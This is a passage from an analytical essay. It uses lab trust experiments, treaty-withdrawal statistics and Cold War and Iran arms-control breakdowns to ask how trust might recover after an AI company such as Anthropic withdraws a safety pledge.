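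We probably can't learn much about AI from the size of the laboratory effects. A 36-point gap after two lies over a few dollars doesn't let us estimate how many years of distrust would follow a broken safety pledge. In the experiments, deception did more lasting harm than selfish behaviour alone, promises lost most of their effect after deception, and amends worked better when they looked voluntary. The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over, because the reasons for them apply to ministries as well as to students.

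### Three readings of one withdrawn pledge

The researchers told Kim's students which kind of violation they were judging, and the tax return was equally wrong in both versions. In a book excerpt published by Macmillan, Kim stresses that what counts is "how the behavior is perceived, not the behavior itself", and notes that a politician's supporters and opponents can put the same conduct in different categories. When an AI company withdraws a pledge, nobody tells the public which kind of violation it was, so people will reach different conclusions.

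Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment supports at least three readings.

| Reading | What went wrong | What should restore trust | What the next kept promise shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence failure | The company promised more than it could deliver | Admitting the error, then a visible success | A lot |
| Integrity failure | The company didn't mean the promise, or dropped it once it became costly | A long run of voluntary sacrifices, if anything | Little, and less still if a law required it |
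| Honest correction | The promise was a mistake, and the company said so openly | A good explanation | About as much as before |

The competence reading is based on Anthropic's statements that the tests in its own rules had proved inconclusive and that the highest security levels might be impossible to reach. Someone who accepts this will think the company was naive in 2023 but not dishonest. They should believe its newer, more modest promises fairly readily, and change their mind about the company quickly if it achieves a difficult goal.

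People who favour the integrity reading can point to the private assurances some staff gave and to employees' early notice of the change. To them, the new promises resemble the note before round 3 from a partner who has already lied twice. They should discount an apology, and they may treat each Risk Report as one the company would have had to produce anyway.

The experiments don't show which of the two is right, and they could mislead us on one point. Schweitzer's participants never learned what their partner had intended, but seeing the partner act against an earlier statement was enough to damage their trust. A withdrawn pledge can look much the same from outside. However, the partner in the game took the money before anyone could react, whereas Anthropic revised its pledge openly, which gave people relying on it at least some warning.

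On the third reading there was no violation, so there is nothing to repair. Trust in Anthropic's candour might even rise. But its promises would become less useful, because a rival can't safely plan around a pledge that the company will openly withdraw when it seems mistaken. Reliance could therefore fall even among people who think Anthropic behaved well. *When Trust Breaks* (Meywirth, Janson and Söllner, 2026), a review of 62 studies involving technology, calls the final stage of the process "recalibrated" trust, which fits this case better than "repaired".

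How a company explains itself can influence which reading people adopt. *To justify or excuse?*, a meta-analysis of 54 samples, found that explanations strongly affect how fair people think a decision is and how they respond to it. Excuses, which deny full responsibility, worked better than justifications, which accept responsibility but argue that the act was right. Anthropic's claim that a lone pause would not make the world safer is a justification, while its claim that parts of the old policy may have been impossible to meet is closer to an excuse. The meta-analysis suggests that the excuse would be better received, though it didn't measure trust itself. An excuse also encourages people to see the broken commitment as a failure of competence, which is the easier of the two kinds of violation to recover from.

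One person can hold more than one reading, as Oliver Habryka did when he approved of the change but still wanted Anthropic held to account. A single measure of "trust in Anthropic" would hide that, along with any split between audiences. We could test the readings if Anthropic met the goals in its safety roadmap for two years, including some that are expensive and that no law requires. People who saw a competence failure should regain trust early in that period, while people who saw an integrity failure should regain it late or never. If both groups regained trust at the same speed, the distinction would matter much less for companies than it does in the laboratory.

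## Do states cooperate less with a country that has left a treaty?

On average, states cooperate slightly less with a country that has left a treaty, mainly if they belonged to that treaty themselves. Countries have been leaving treaties and international organisations for over a century, usually in public, so their record is far longer than that of AI companies. The stakes are also higher than in a laboratory game.

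### What happens after an exit

In *Damaged Relations* (2023), Averell Schmidt used the United Nations' treaty register to follow 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010. States ratified these treaties 74,255 times and withdrew 1,430 times. Many withdrawals were uncontroversial, as when the members of the Warsaw Pact ended it together in 1991. Schmidt therefore looked for unilateral exits, in which one country leaves and the others still have to obey the treaty. Schmidt found 572 and concentrated on the 222 that were the first from their treaty, because one exit often prompts others and the remaining members may react to later exits before they happen.

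Schmidt measured cooperation by counting how many of the leaver's existing treaties another country joins each year. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already ratified, so Canada's score towards the United States was four.

A fall in this score after an exit could be part of an existing trend, so Schmidt compared each treaty member with up to five non-members that had traded and cooperated with the leaver to a similar degree over the previous four years. For example, if members went from joining 2.0 treaties a year with the leaver to 1.8, while similar non-members went from 2.0 to 1.9, the estimated effect of the exit would be a fall of 0.1, the difference between the two declines.

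Schmidt found that members joined 7.9% fewer treaties with the leaver than this comparison predicted over seven years, counting the year of the exit. The shortfall was 5.3% one year after the exit and 9.8% after four years. An average treaty has about 25 members, which together ratify about 339 treaties with the leaver over the seven years, compared with about 368 had it stayed.

Members still cooperated less with the country that had left ten years after its exit than they had before, but this finding is weaker because it comes from simple averages. The matched comparison covers only seven years. The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction, since Schmidt found a fall of only 2% to 3.4% when using a standard regression without matching.

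### Damaged relationships or a bad reputation?

The fall in cooperation has three obvious explanations. The leaver's interests may have already moved away from everyone else's, causing both the exit and the fall. The exit may give the leaver a general reputation for unreliability. Or it may damage the leaver's relations specifically with the countries that remain in the treaty, which is Schmidt's own view.

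If the exit were only a symptom, cooperation should usually start to fall before it, since governments tend to argue and threaten for years before they leave. Schmidt tested this by treating each exit as if it had happened up to five years earlier, and found no consistent fall before the real date.

Schmidt found no significant change in how much non-members cooperated with a country after it left a treaty. If leaving damaged a country's general reputation, non-members who heard about the exit should also have cooperated less. Treaty withdrawals are public, and inattention seems unlikely to explain the result. If non-members hadn't noticed the exits, the gap between members and non-members should have been widest for small, obscure treaties. Instead, it was wider for treaties with at least 20 members and for exits by major powers, both of which attract more attention.

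The material harm an exit caused also mattered. Leaving an economic or security treaty tends to harm a country's partners directly, and after such exits the partners also joined fewer human rights and environmental treaties with that country. Exits from human rights and environmental treaties had less effect on cooperation in other areas.

Still, it is too early to rule out a general reputation. A government deciding whether to join a treaty with a hundred members will seldom care much about one of them, so Schmidt's measure could easily miss mild distrust among non-members. Other measures do show a reaction from outsiders. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that leaving an international organisation was associated with worse ratings of a country's political risk and a lower chance of election to the UN Security Council. Risk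 analysts don't belong to these organisations, so they can't be basing their ratings on their own experience of the exit.

Leaving a treaty probably reduces cooperation both by damaging relationships with the other members and by harming the country's reputation, but the evidence is stronger for damaged relationships. If the same holds for AI, a company that abandons a shared promise, such as the Seoul commitments, would most damage its relationships with the other signatories and the governments that organised the commitments. Anthropic's pause commitment was unilateral, so the closest equivalents to fellow signatories are the people who relied on it, such as recruits who joined because of it.

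### Does past conduct matter at all?

Scholars of international security have argued about reputation since the 1960s. Most of the debate is about threats, especially whether a country that backs down in one crisis will be less credible in the next. Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a country's commitments depend on one another, so backing down in one place makes its commitments elsewhere less credible. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo supported this view with statistics in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), finding that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges.

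Daryl Press took the opposite side in *Calculating Credibility*, arguing that leaders judge a threat by whether the other country has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to do so. Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly let his deadlines over Berlin pass between 1958 and 1961, yet Western officials took Soviet threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew.

Jonathan Mercer was also sceptical about reputation, but for a psychological reason. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), he argued that people attribute unwelcome behaviour to character and welcome behaviour to circumstances. The same act can therefore give a country a bad reputation with one audience but not another.

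Mercer's argument fits Schmidt's results well. If Mercer is right, treaty members will see an exit as evidence of the leaver's character because they dislike it, while countries that lost nothing can blame the circumstances. When France pulled out of a NATO agreement on allied forces in 1966, its allies spoke of betrayal. Japan, a Western-aligned country outside NATO, said almost nothing in public. The Soviet ambassador said his country would be happy to sign a treaty with France.

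The two sides also disagree about what should happen when a new leader takes office.

| What others go by | What should happen after a change of leader |
|---|---|
| The country's past conduct | Distrust continues, because the new leader inherits the record |
| The leader's past conduct | Distrust fades, because the new leader has a clean record |
| Present power and interests | Cooperation recovers if the new leader wants it, whatever happened before |

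Schmidt compared exits followed by a change of leader within six years with exits where the same leader stayed. Cooperation fell by about the same amount in both cases, which suggests that other states hold the exit against the country. But this is a fairly weak test of Press's view, because many new leaders keep their predecessor's policies. A leader who arrived in the fifth year would also have had little time to make a difference. A better test would include only new leaders who reversed the decision to leave.

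France is the best counterexample. NATO members joined fewer treaties with France after it left the alliance's military command in 1966, but the number had returned to its old level by 1972, after Charles de Gaulle had left office. France's allies had seen the exit as de Gaulle's personal policy and expected to outlast him. President Lyndon Johnson had also ordered American officials to avoid recriminations, although several of them still pushed for terms that would punish France.

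A change of leader can even cause distrust if other countries expect the next one to change course again. Lauren Sukin and Helen Webley-Brown found that polarisation in the United States lowers foreign confidence in its commitments, including its nuclear guarantees, whichever party is in power (University of Oxford, *America's deep political divisions eroding trust, new study finds*).

### Why nine security treaties are too few

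Only nine of the 222 exits in Schmidt's data were from security treaties, compared with 121 from economic ones. Nine cases are too few to estimate separately how leaving a security treaty affects later cooperation. The effect might well be different, since leaving a trade agreement costs a country's partners money, while leaving an arms agreement may force them to rearm.

Schmidt also left out treaties between two countries, because the register often doesn't show which one ended the treaty. This excludes most of the nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow. Exits had a weaker effect between about 1960 and 1980, when the superpowers negotiated many of their first arms agreements, and the strongest effect after the Soviet Union collapsed.

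Almost all the exits were also lawful, since the leaver failed to give the notice the treaty required in only two of the 222 cases. The register doesn't record countries that stayed in a treaty while ignoring it. Schmidt therefore measured the damage done by the equivalent of openly revising an AI pledge. Secret cheating probably does more damage, as lying did in Schweitzer's trust game.

### How many leavers come back?

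A country can also repair the break by rejoining. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas used a dataset of 488 exits from international organisations between 1914 and 2022. In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, they divided these into 387 voluntary withdrawals and 101 suspensions, in which the other members force a country out. Half of the countries that withdrew later returned to the same organisation, as did almost 80% of those suspended. Overall, about 56% of exits ended in a return, and that share should rise as more of the recent leavers rejoin.

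States that rejoined an organisation often took years or decades to do so. By 2017 the United States had rejoined six organisations, according to dates in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), also by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. It returned between 5 and 52 years after announcing its exit, with a median of 14. Indonesia was out of the International Monetary Fund for two years and Poland for 36.

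These gaps don't measure how long trust took to recover, because the original reason for leaving often lasted for most of the time away. The table gives four examples.

| Country and organisation | Announced exit or left | Returned | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, International Whaling Commission | 1959 | 1962 | The commission had adjusted its whaling policies |
| South Africa, International Organization for Migration | 1980 | 1997 | Apartheid had ended |
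| United States, UNESCO (first exit) | 1983 | 2003 | UNESCO had cut its budget and changed its hiring; Washington wanted support for the Iraq war |
| United States, UNESCO (second exit) | 2018 | 2023 | There was a new president, who wanted to counter China's influence |

South Africa was away for 17 years but returned only three years after its first free election. Similarly, the Seychelles left the Southern African Development Community in 2003, when it was short of foreign currency and owed about $550,000 a year in contributions, and rejoined once its finances had improved.

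If broken commitments show hysteresis, we would expect the other members to demand more from a country that wants to return. Organisations often set conditions for suspended countries, but sometimes readmit them before they have fully met those conditions. A country that left voluntarily often sets the terms of its own return. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that two-thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate change. The United States, for example, rejoined UNESCO in 2003 after the organisation made reforms that the country had wanted.

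Countries that leave to bargain are probably more willing to return than those that leave for good, so we may learn little from the return rate about a company that drops a pledge because it is expensive. Leaving to bargain also affects other treaties. Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, found that an exit speeds up reform of the treaty concerned but slows reform of similar treaties with similar members, and that the net effect is slower reform.

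A country's own laws can make rejoining a treaty harder than leaving it. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would withdraw from the UN climate treaty, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Lawfare's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026) describes as unsettled whether a president acting alone can leave such a treaty, and whether a later president acting alone can rejoin it. If a president can leave alone but a later one needs a new two-thirds vote in the Senate to rejoin, the country could stay out even when its president and every other member want it back.

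A return may not last, either. The United States has announced a third exit from UNESCO, which takes effect on 31 December 2026.

### Hysteresis, slow recovery or a modest lasting cost?

The first part of the test is whether the pressure behind the exit eased. Schmidt's data can't be used to check this, because the treaty register doesn't record why a country left or whether its reasons still apply. Many of the countries that left may have stayed out for the whole decade, and their former partners would then have had a continuing grievance as well as the memory of the exit. The leadership comparison is the nearest substitute, but a change of leader is a poor guide to whether the pressure has eased.

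On average, cooperation hadn't returned to its old strength after ten years, but it could still do so later. If a 7.9% shortfall faded as slowly as Blanchard and Summers estimated for British unemployment, at 7% a year, it would still be about 3.8% after a decade. That would be hard to distinguish from a permanent loss, given how much Schmidt's estimates vary with the method.

The third part is delay and extra conditions. France's relations with its allies recovered within about six years, and many countries have rejoined organisations, often on terms no harder than before. This evidence points towards slow recovery rather than hysteresis, although the half of withdrawals that were never reversed could include some cases of hysteresis.

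The 7.9% drop in Schmidt is therefore best described as modest but lasting. Former partners still joined more than nine-tenths of the treaties they would otherwise have joined with the leaver, so cooperation did not collapse as it does in the models where distrust ends all contact. Whether the loss is hysteresis depends on what happens after the leaver returns. Combining the two datasets could help settle this by showing whether fellow members go back to joining treaties with a country at the old rate once it has rejoined the organisation it left.

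## How long did arms control take to recover after agreements broke down?

Arms control took about two years to recover in the fastest case, and several broken agreements have never been replaced. Schmidt's statistics leave out most nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow, so we examine those individually. In most of the cases without a recovery, the rivalry behind the breakdown never eased, so we can't tell from them whether the breakdown itself did lasting harm. The best test is the attempt to revive the Iran nuclear deal in 2021 and 2022, because by then the American president who left the deal had lost office to one who promised to restore it.

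### The test moratorium of 1958

In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had signed nothing, and no inspectors checked on them. President Eisenhower let the American promise expire at the end of 1959, though he said he would give notice before any test. The Soviet government had promised not to test unless the Western powers resumed, and France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing. Its tests that autumn included the largest man-made explosion ever, at about 50 megatons.

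The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the Soviet Union's return to testing. A series as large as the Soviet one takes months to prepare, so American officials concluded that Moscow had been getting ready while its diplomats were still negotiating. In March 1962 President Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. This is consistent with hysteresis, because the United States now required stricter terms for the same promise.

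On 5 August 1963, 23 months after the Soviet tests resumed, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened the American and Soviet leaders, the Berlin crisis had cooled, and both countries' militaries had finished a long series of tests. The negotiators also gave up on banning underground tests. Inspectors might be needed to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year while the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty banned only tests in the air, in space or under water, which can be detected from far away.

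The treaty was narrower than the moratorium, which had covered every kind of test. The Soviet Union didn't stop testing underground until 1990, and the United States until 1992. A treaty banning all tests followed in 1996 but has never entered into force. So part of the old commitment came back within two years, and the rest took about thirty. The breach probably explains little of that longer delay, because the two sides had been arguing about inspections before it.

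### From SALT II to the 1987 missile treaty

In June 1979 Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, which would have limited each side to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, and later to 2,250. The treaty was already in trouble in the Senate when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and it never held one. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites this as an example of politics intruding on arms control, which the two governments usually tried to keep separate from their other disputes.

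Both sides broadly kept to SALT II's limits anyway until the United States exceeded them in 1986. They opened talks in 1981 on missiles based in Europe. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in Europe, and returned in March 1985, just as Mikhail Gorbachev took power. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the military, and in February 1987 he stopped insisting that any deal on these missiles also limit American missile defences. He and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December, nearly eight years after Carter shelved SALT II. It eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km.

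Eight years is fast only compared with the cases below, and the INF Treaty covered different weapons from SALT II. The two countries didn't sign another treaty on long-range weapons until START in July 1991. Still, cooperation recovered before Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, even though their invasion had stopped SALT II.

The new terms were also stricter. The INF Treaty let each side inspect the other's bases and station inspectors permanently outside a missile factory. Moscow had refused such inspections for decades. We can't attribute the change to the failure of SALT II, though, because Washington had wanted inspections long before that.

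### The treaties on missile defence and medium-range missiles

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 strictly limited defences against long-range missiles, on the theory that neither side would attack if it couldn't stop the retaliation. President George W. Bush wanted defences against smaller hostile states such as North Korea. The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 and withdrew in June 2002. The next day, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Both countries had ratified START II, but it had never taken effect because Russia had made it depend on the ABM Treaty.

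Limits on the number of warheads survived. Three weeks before the American exit took effect, Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each country to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads by the end of 2012. The treaty had no inspections and relied on those of the 1991 START treaty. After START expired in December 2009, the two countries had no inspections for 14 months, until New START entered into force.

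The other two limits were never restored. No agreement since 2002 has capped the number of missile interceptors, and Russia has deployed new land-based missiles with several warheads. But the missile threat that led the United States to leave the treaty also grew. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, and in 2017 it tested a missile that could reach the United States. So we would expect the United States to want missile defences even if it had never left the treaty.

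The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty may still have made later agreements harder to reach. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's response to the withdrawal. The United States now insists that any new treaty cover Russia's "novel" systems. But Putin had an obvious interest in blaming Washington, and Russia might have built some of these weapons anyway.

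The INF Treaty ended in August 2019. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so inspectors could not settle the dispute. Washington also worried about China, which had never signed the treaty and had built many missiles of the kind it banned. The United States tested such a missile 16 days after leaving. In 2024 it sent a launcher to the Philippines, and Russia fired a new medium-range missile at Ukraine. In August 2025 Russia dropped its promise not to deploy such missiles first. Nothing has replaced the treaty after seven years, but the American concerns about Russia and China also remain.

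### New START

New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In 2021 the two countries extended it for five years, the longest extension it allowed. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, stopped sending data about its forces, and said he would resume only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine. The United States responded by ceasing to send its own data. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* calls Russia's suspension an attempt to use the treaty as leverage.

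The limits held up much better than the checks. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though the department thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Donald Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally answered. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The United States wanted a new treaty that also covered Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to take part and said the countries with the largest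 arsenals should cut first.

Little had changed by December. In September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said in October that there was no arms control dialogue beyond occasional meetings on the sidelines of events, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association notes in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, without tangible results on arms control.

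This does not show hysteresis, because only ten months have passed and both sides still have their reasons for letting the treaty go. Russia still wants a broader change in American policy first. The American demand to include China is unrelated to Russia's suspension, since Trump's first administration had already made it in 2020.

The treaty's end could still create obstacles that outlast its causes. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines within many months and up to 400 more to its land-based missiles over a longer period, while Russia could add roughly 400 to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. Either country could later remove these warheads, so the increase would be easier to reverse than a new weapons programme. The Federation also warns that budget cuts have left American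 agencies with less capacity to implement a new agreement, but the United States could have made those cuts even while the treaty was working well.

### North Korea's freeze

In October 1994 North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, a deal with the United States that was not a treaty. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency would check the freeze. In return, the United States promised fuel oil and two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. The reactors fell years behind schedule, and in October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The oil deliveries stopped, and by the end of the year North Korea had expelled the inspectors. It then extracted plutonium from 8,000 fuel rods stored under the deal, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

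After the Bush administration became more willing to bargain, North Korea shut the reactor again in July 2007 and readmitted inspectors, four and a half years after expelling them. But the recovery lasted less than two years. Talks broke down in December 2008 over how to verify North Korea's account of its past nuclear work, and the inspectors left for good in April 2009. Trump's meetings with Kim Jong Un in 2018 and 2019 produced no new freeze.

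A freeze was worth less to the United States in 2007 than in 1994, because North Korea now had bombs. The United States therefore needed a full declaration and eventually disarmament, a much bigger concession than closing a reactor. In 2022 Kim called the country's nuclear status irreversible. On this reading, what North Korea built after the breakdown made the old deal obsolete. But the deal may have been bound to fail anyway, since North Korea seems to have started work on enrichment while the freeze was still in force. We can't tell from this case which explanation is right.

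### The Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Trump pulled the United States out on 8 May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the IAEA had found Iran within the deal's main limits. Iran stayed in for another year and then abandoned the limits step by step. According to the Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA's Nuclear Limits*, the IAEA confirmed on 1 July 2019 that Iran had exceeded its uranium stockpile limit. The Iran Primer's *Biden & Iran* reports that Iran began enriching uranium at the underground Fordow plant in November 2019 and began enriching to 20% there in January 2021. Iran reached 60% that April.

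These percentages are the share of the uranium that is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Bombs typically use about 90%. Most of the enrichment work is done at low percentages, so uranium at 3.67% has already had about two-thirds of the work needed for a bomb, and uranium at 60% has had about 99%. The table compares the limits listed in the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance* with Iran's position just before Israel attacked it in June 2025, as estimated in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

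| | Limit under the deal | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | 60% |
| Enriched uranium | 202 kg (300 kg in gas form) | 9,875 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | None | 441 kg |
| Centrifuges installed | 6,104, all of the oldest type | More than 20,000, including newer types |

By the IAEA's yardstick, 441 kg at 60% would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

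Joe Biden took office in January 2021 having promised to rejoin the deal, and indirect talks began in April. Eight rounds in Vienna had produced a nearly final text by March 2022, according to the Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation. Negotiators had settled most of the technical questions about what Iran would dismantle and which sanctions the United States would lift. But The Iran Primer's *After Long Delay, U.S.-Iran Talks in Qatar Falter* reports that Iran also wanted Washington to remove the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, from the American list of terrorist organisations. Trump had added the Guard Corps to the list in April 2019, so this obstacle didn't exist when the deal was made or when the United States left it.

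Iran also demanded guarantees that no future president would abandon the deal again. The United States replied that it could not legally bind a later administration, as The Algemeiner's *Chances for Iran Nuclear Deal Worse After Doha Talks* (2022) reports. Another attempt failed that August, partly because Iran wanted the IAEA to close an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites.

The failure to revive the 2015 Iran nuclear deal is the strongest evidence for hysteresis in the history of arms control. The United States had a new president and both governments said they wanted to restore the deal, but they did not. Iran also demanded guarantees against another American exit, which it had not required in 2015.

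The test isn't perfect, because the pressure had only partly eased. Biden kept most of Trump's sanctions in place during the talks. Iranians elected a hard-line president, Ebrahim Raisi, in June 2021, and leading Republicans said they would tear up any new deal. So even without any resentment about the first US exit, Iran had a good reason to expect a second, and Trump did win back the presidency in 2024. If Biden could have offered credible guarantees, the deal might have returned within four years of the exit.

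We can't learn much more about the 2018 exit from later events, because two wars intervened. Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Israel and the United States attacked again in February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers. The June 2026 memorandum meant to end the war required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions but not end them permanently (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). It left the other nuclear issues to two months of further talks (Arab News, *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran's nuclear program*, 2026).

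Those talks had produced no nuclear agreement by late November. *Iran-US deal still out of reach despite heightened diplomatic efforts* (Hafezi, 2026) quotes an Iranian official who said nuclear talks could start only after the United States met Iran's conditions for reopening the strait. Nine days later, Trump said he didn't need a deal (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). Both sides now ask for more than they did in 2015. The United States wants written guarantees that Iran will not resume enrichment, while an Iranian deputy foreign minister said Tehran had lost trust in the talks and set out seven demands, according to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az.

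### How the cases compare

| Agreement | Breakdown | Did the original pressure ease? | What came back | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | Soviet tests, September 1961 | Yes | Ban on all but underground tests | 2 years |
| SALT II | Shelved, January 1980 | Largely, after 1985 | INF Treaty, then START for long-range weapons | 8 years, then 11 |
| ABM Treaty | US exit, June 2002 | No | Nothing | None after 24 years |
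| START II | Russia abandoned it, June 2002 | No | Limits on warhead numbers, but no ban on land-based missiles with several warheads | Ban still absent after 24 years |
| INF Treaty | US exit, August 2019 | No | Nothing | None after 7 years |
| New START | Suspended 2023, expired February 2026 | No | A conditional Russian promise to respect the limits | No new treaty after 10 months |
| Agreed Framework | Inspectors expelled, December 2002 | For a time | Freeze and inspectors, until 2009 | 4.5 years |
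| Iran deal | US exit, May 2018 | Partly, in 2021 and 2022 | Nearly final text, never adopted | None after 8 years |

The pressure eased at least partly in four cases, and some form of cooperation returned in three of them, after two to eight years. The sample is too small for an average to mean much, and all the cases involve the United States, where a new president can reverse policy every four years.

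### Separating the breakdown from the rivalry

The demands that parties make after a breakdown can indicate whether it did lasting harm. Iran demanded guarantees and Kennedy insisted on inspections because an earlier promise had been broken. The United States wanted China included in a successor to New START because of China's missiles, and would probably have demanded this whatever Russia had done. Governments may also bring up old betrayals as a bargaining tactic, so demands that follow a broken promise suggest lasting harm but do not prove it.

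The best-documented lasting harm is the loss of inspections. Inspectors use seals, cameras and visits to keep an unbroken record of where nuclear material and equipment are, which the IAEA calls "continuity of knowledge". In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. The IAEA says it will never be able to restore its record of how many centrifuges and key parts Iran has made. If inspectors returned with full access, they could count everything Iran showed them but could not be sure they had seen everything.

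The uranium itself is now also missing from the record. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the highly enriched stock is still unaccounted for and that the only plant the IAEA inspected in the previous quarter was the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan is, or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran blames the bombing. Its ambassador told the IAEA's board that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. Whoever is to blame, a future deal will have to start with a long search that the 2015 deal didn't need.

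New weapons can make an agreement harder to rebuild, but they can also make one easier to reach if a country is willing to give them up. North Korea's bombs made a simple freeze inadequate. Iran's engineers can't unlearn what they discovered about advanced centrifuges, though Iran could dilute its uranium or ship it abroad, as it did under the original deal. In Europe, the American missiles that led the Soviet delegation to walk out of talks in 1983 also gave Moscow a reason to return, because it could now trade its own missiles for their removal.

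Domestic politics slowed recovery in several cases, but it had often made the original agreement fragile too. SALT II faced a hostile Senate before the invasion of Afghanistan, and Republicans opposed the Iran deal from the start. The terrorist listing of the Revolutionary Guards is a clearer example of harm from a breakdown, because the policy that took the United States out of the deal also produced the listing, and undoing it would have hurt Biden politically.

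Distrust alone seems to have delayed new agreements less than we might expect. Washington and Moscow distrusted each other throughout the Cold War, yet they signed treaties whenever both saw an advantage and could check the terms. Kennedy's demand for inspections lasted only 15 months. In June 1963 he promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others didn't, because he could detect cheating without inspectors. Iran's distrust was harder to overcome because it concerned what a future U.S. president would do, which inspectors can't verify.

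### Inspected treaties and company pledges

The test moratorium of 1958 is a closer match for AI companies' safety pledges than any of the treaties. It consisted of parallel voluntary promises without inspectors to enforce them, and each side worried that the other was secretly preparing to break it. But the United States could detect most Soviet tests from a distance, whereas a company can't detect a rival's undisclosed training run and might not know for months that the rival had broken a pause commitment. A promise to publish a safety framework is more like a ban on atmospheric tests, since anyone can see whether a company has kept it. If AI pledges recover as nuclear ones did, promises that are easy to check should return first.

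Companies also have less to lose when a pledge fails. The most permanent damage in the Iranian case came from breaking a long record of inspections, and most AI companies have no comparable record of outside inspections. But they would still have built more powerful models by the time a pledge was restored, and those models could make its old terms inadequate, just as North Korea's bombs made a freeze inadequate.

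A company's board can restore a pledge at a single meeting, without a foreign government's signature or a two-thirds vote in the Senate. So the years that states needed to negotiate and ratify treaties are a poor guide to how long a company would take. But even a delay of about two years, like the one before the 1963 treaty, would be serious in AI, because companies release several generations of models in that time.

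Companies face almost the same problem that helped to defeat the Iran talks. Biden couldn't promise that the next president would stay in the deal, and a board that restores a pause commitment can't promise that a later board won't revise it again. But unlike the United States government in the Iran talks, a company operates under a government that can turn its promise into law, and it can sign contracts that bind whoever runs it next.

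## What happens to the sharing of safety information when trust fails?

AI companies have few outside inspectors, so governments and rivals learn about most dangers only if a company tells them. Some exchanges of safety information have survived a loss of trust or legal protection, one of them by moving to a neutral body. But the United States took 24 years to fully restore intelligence sharing with New Zealand. It is also hard to notice when a company stops sharing information.

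### Why companies keep quiet

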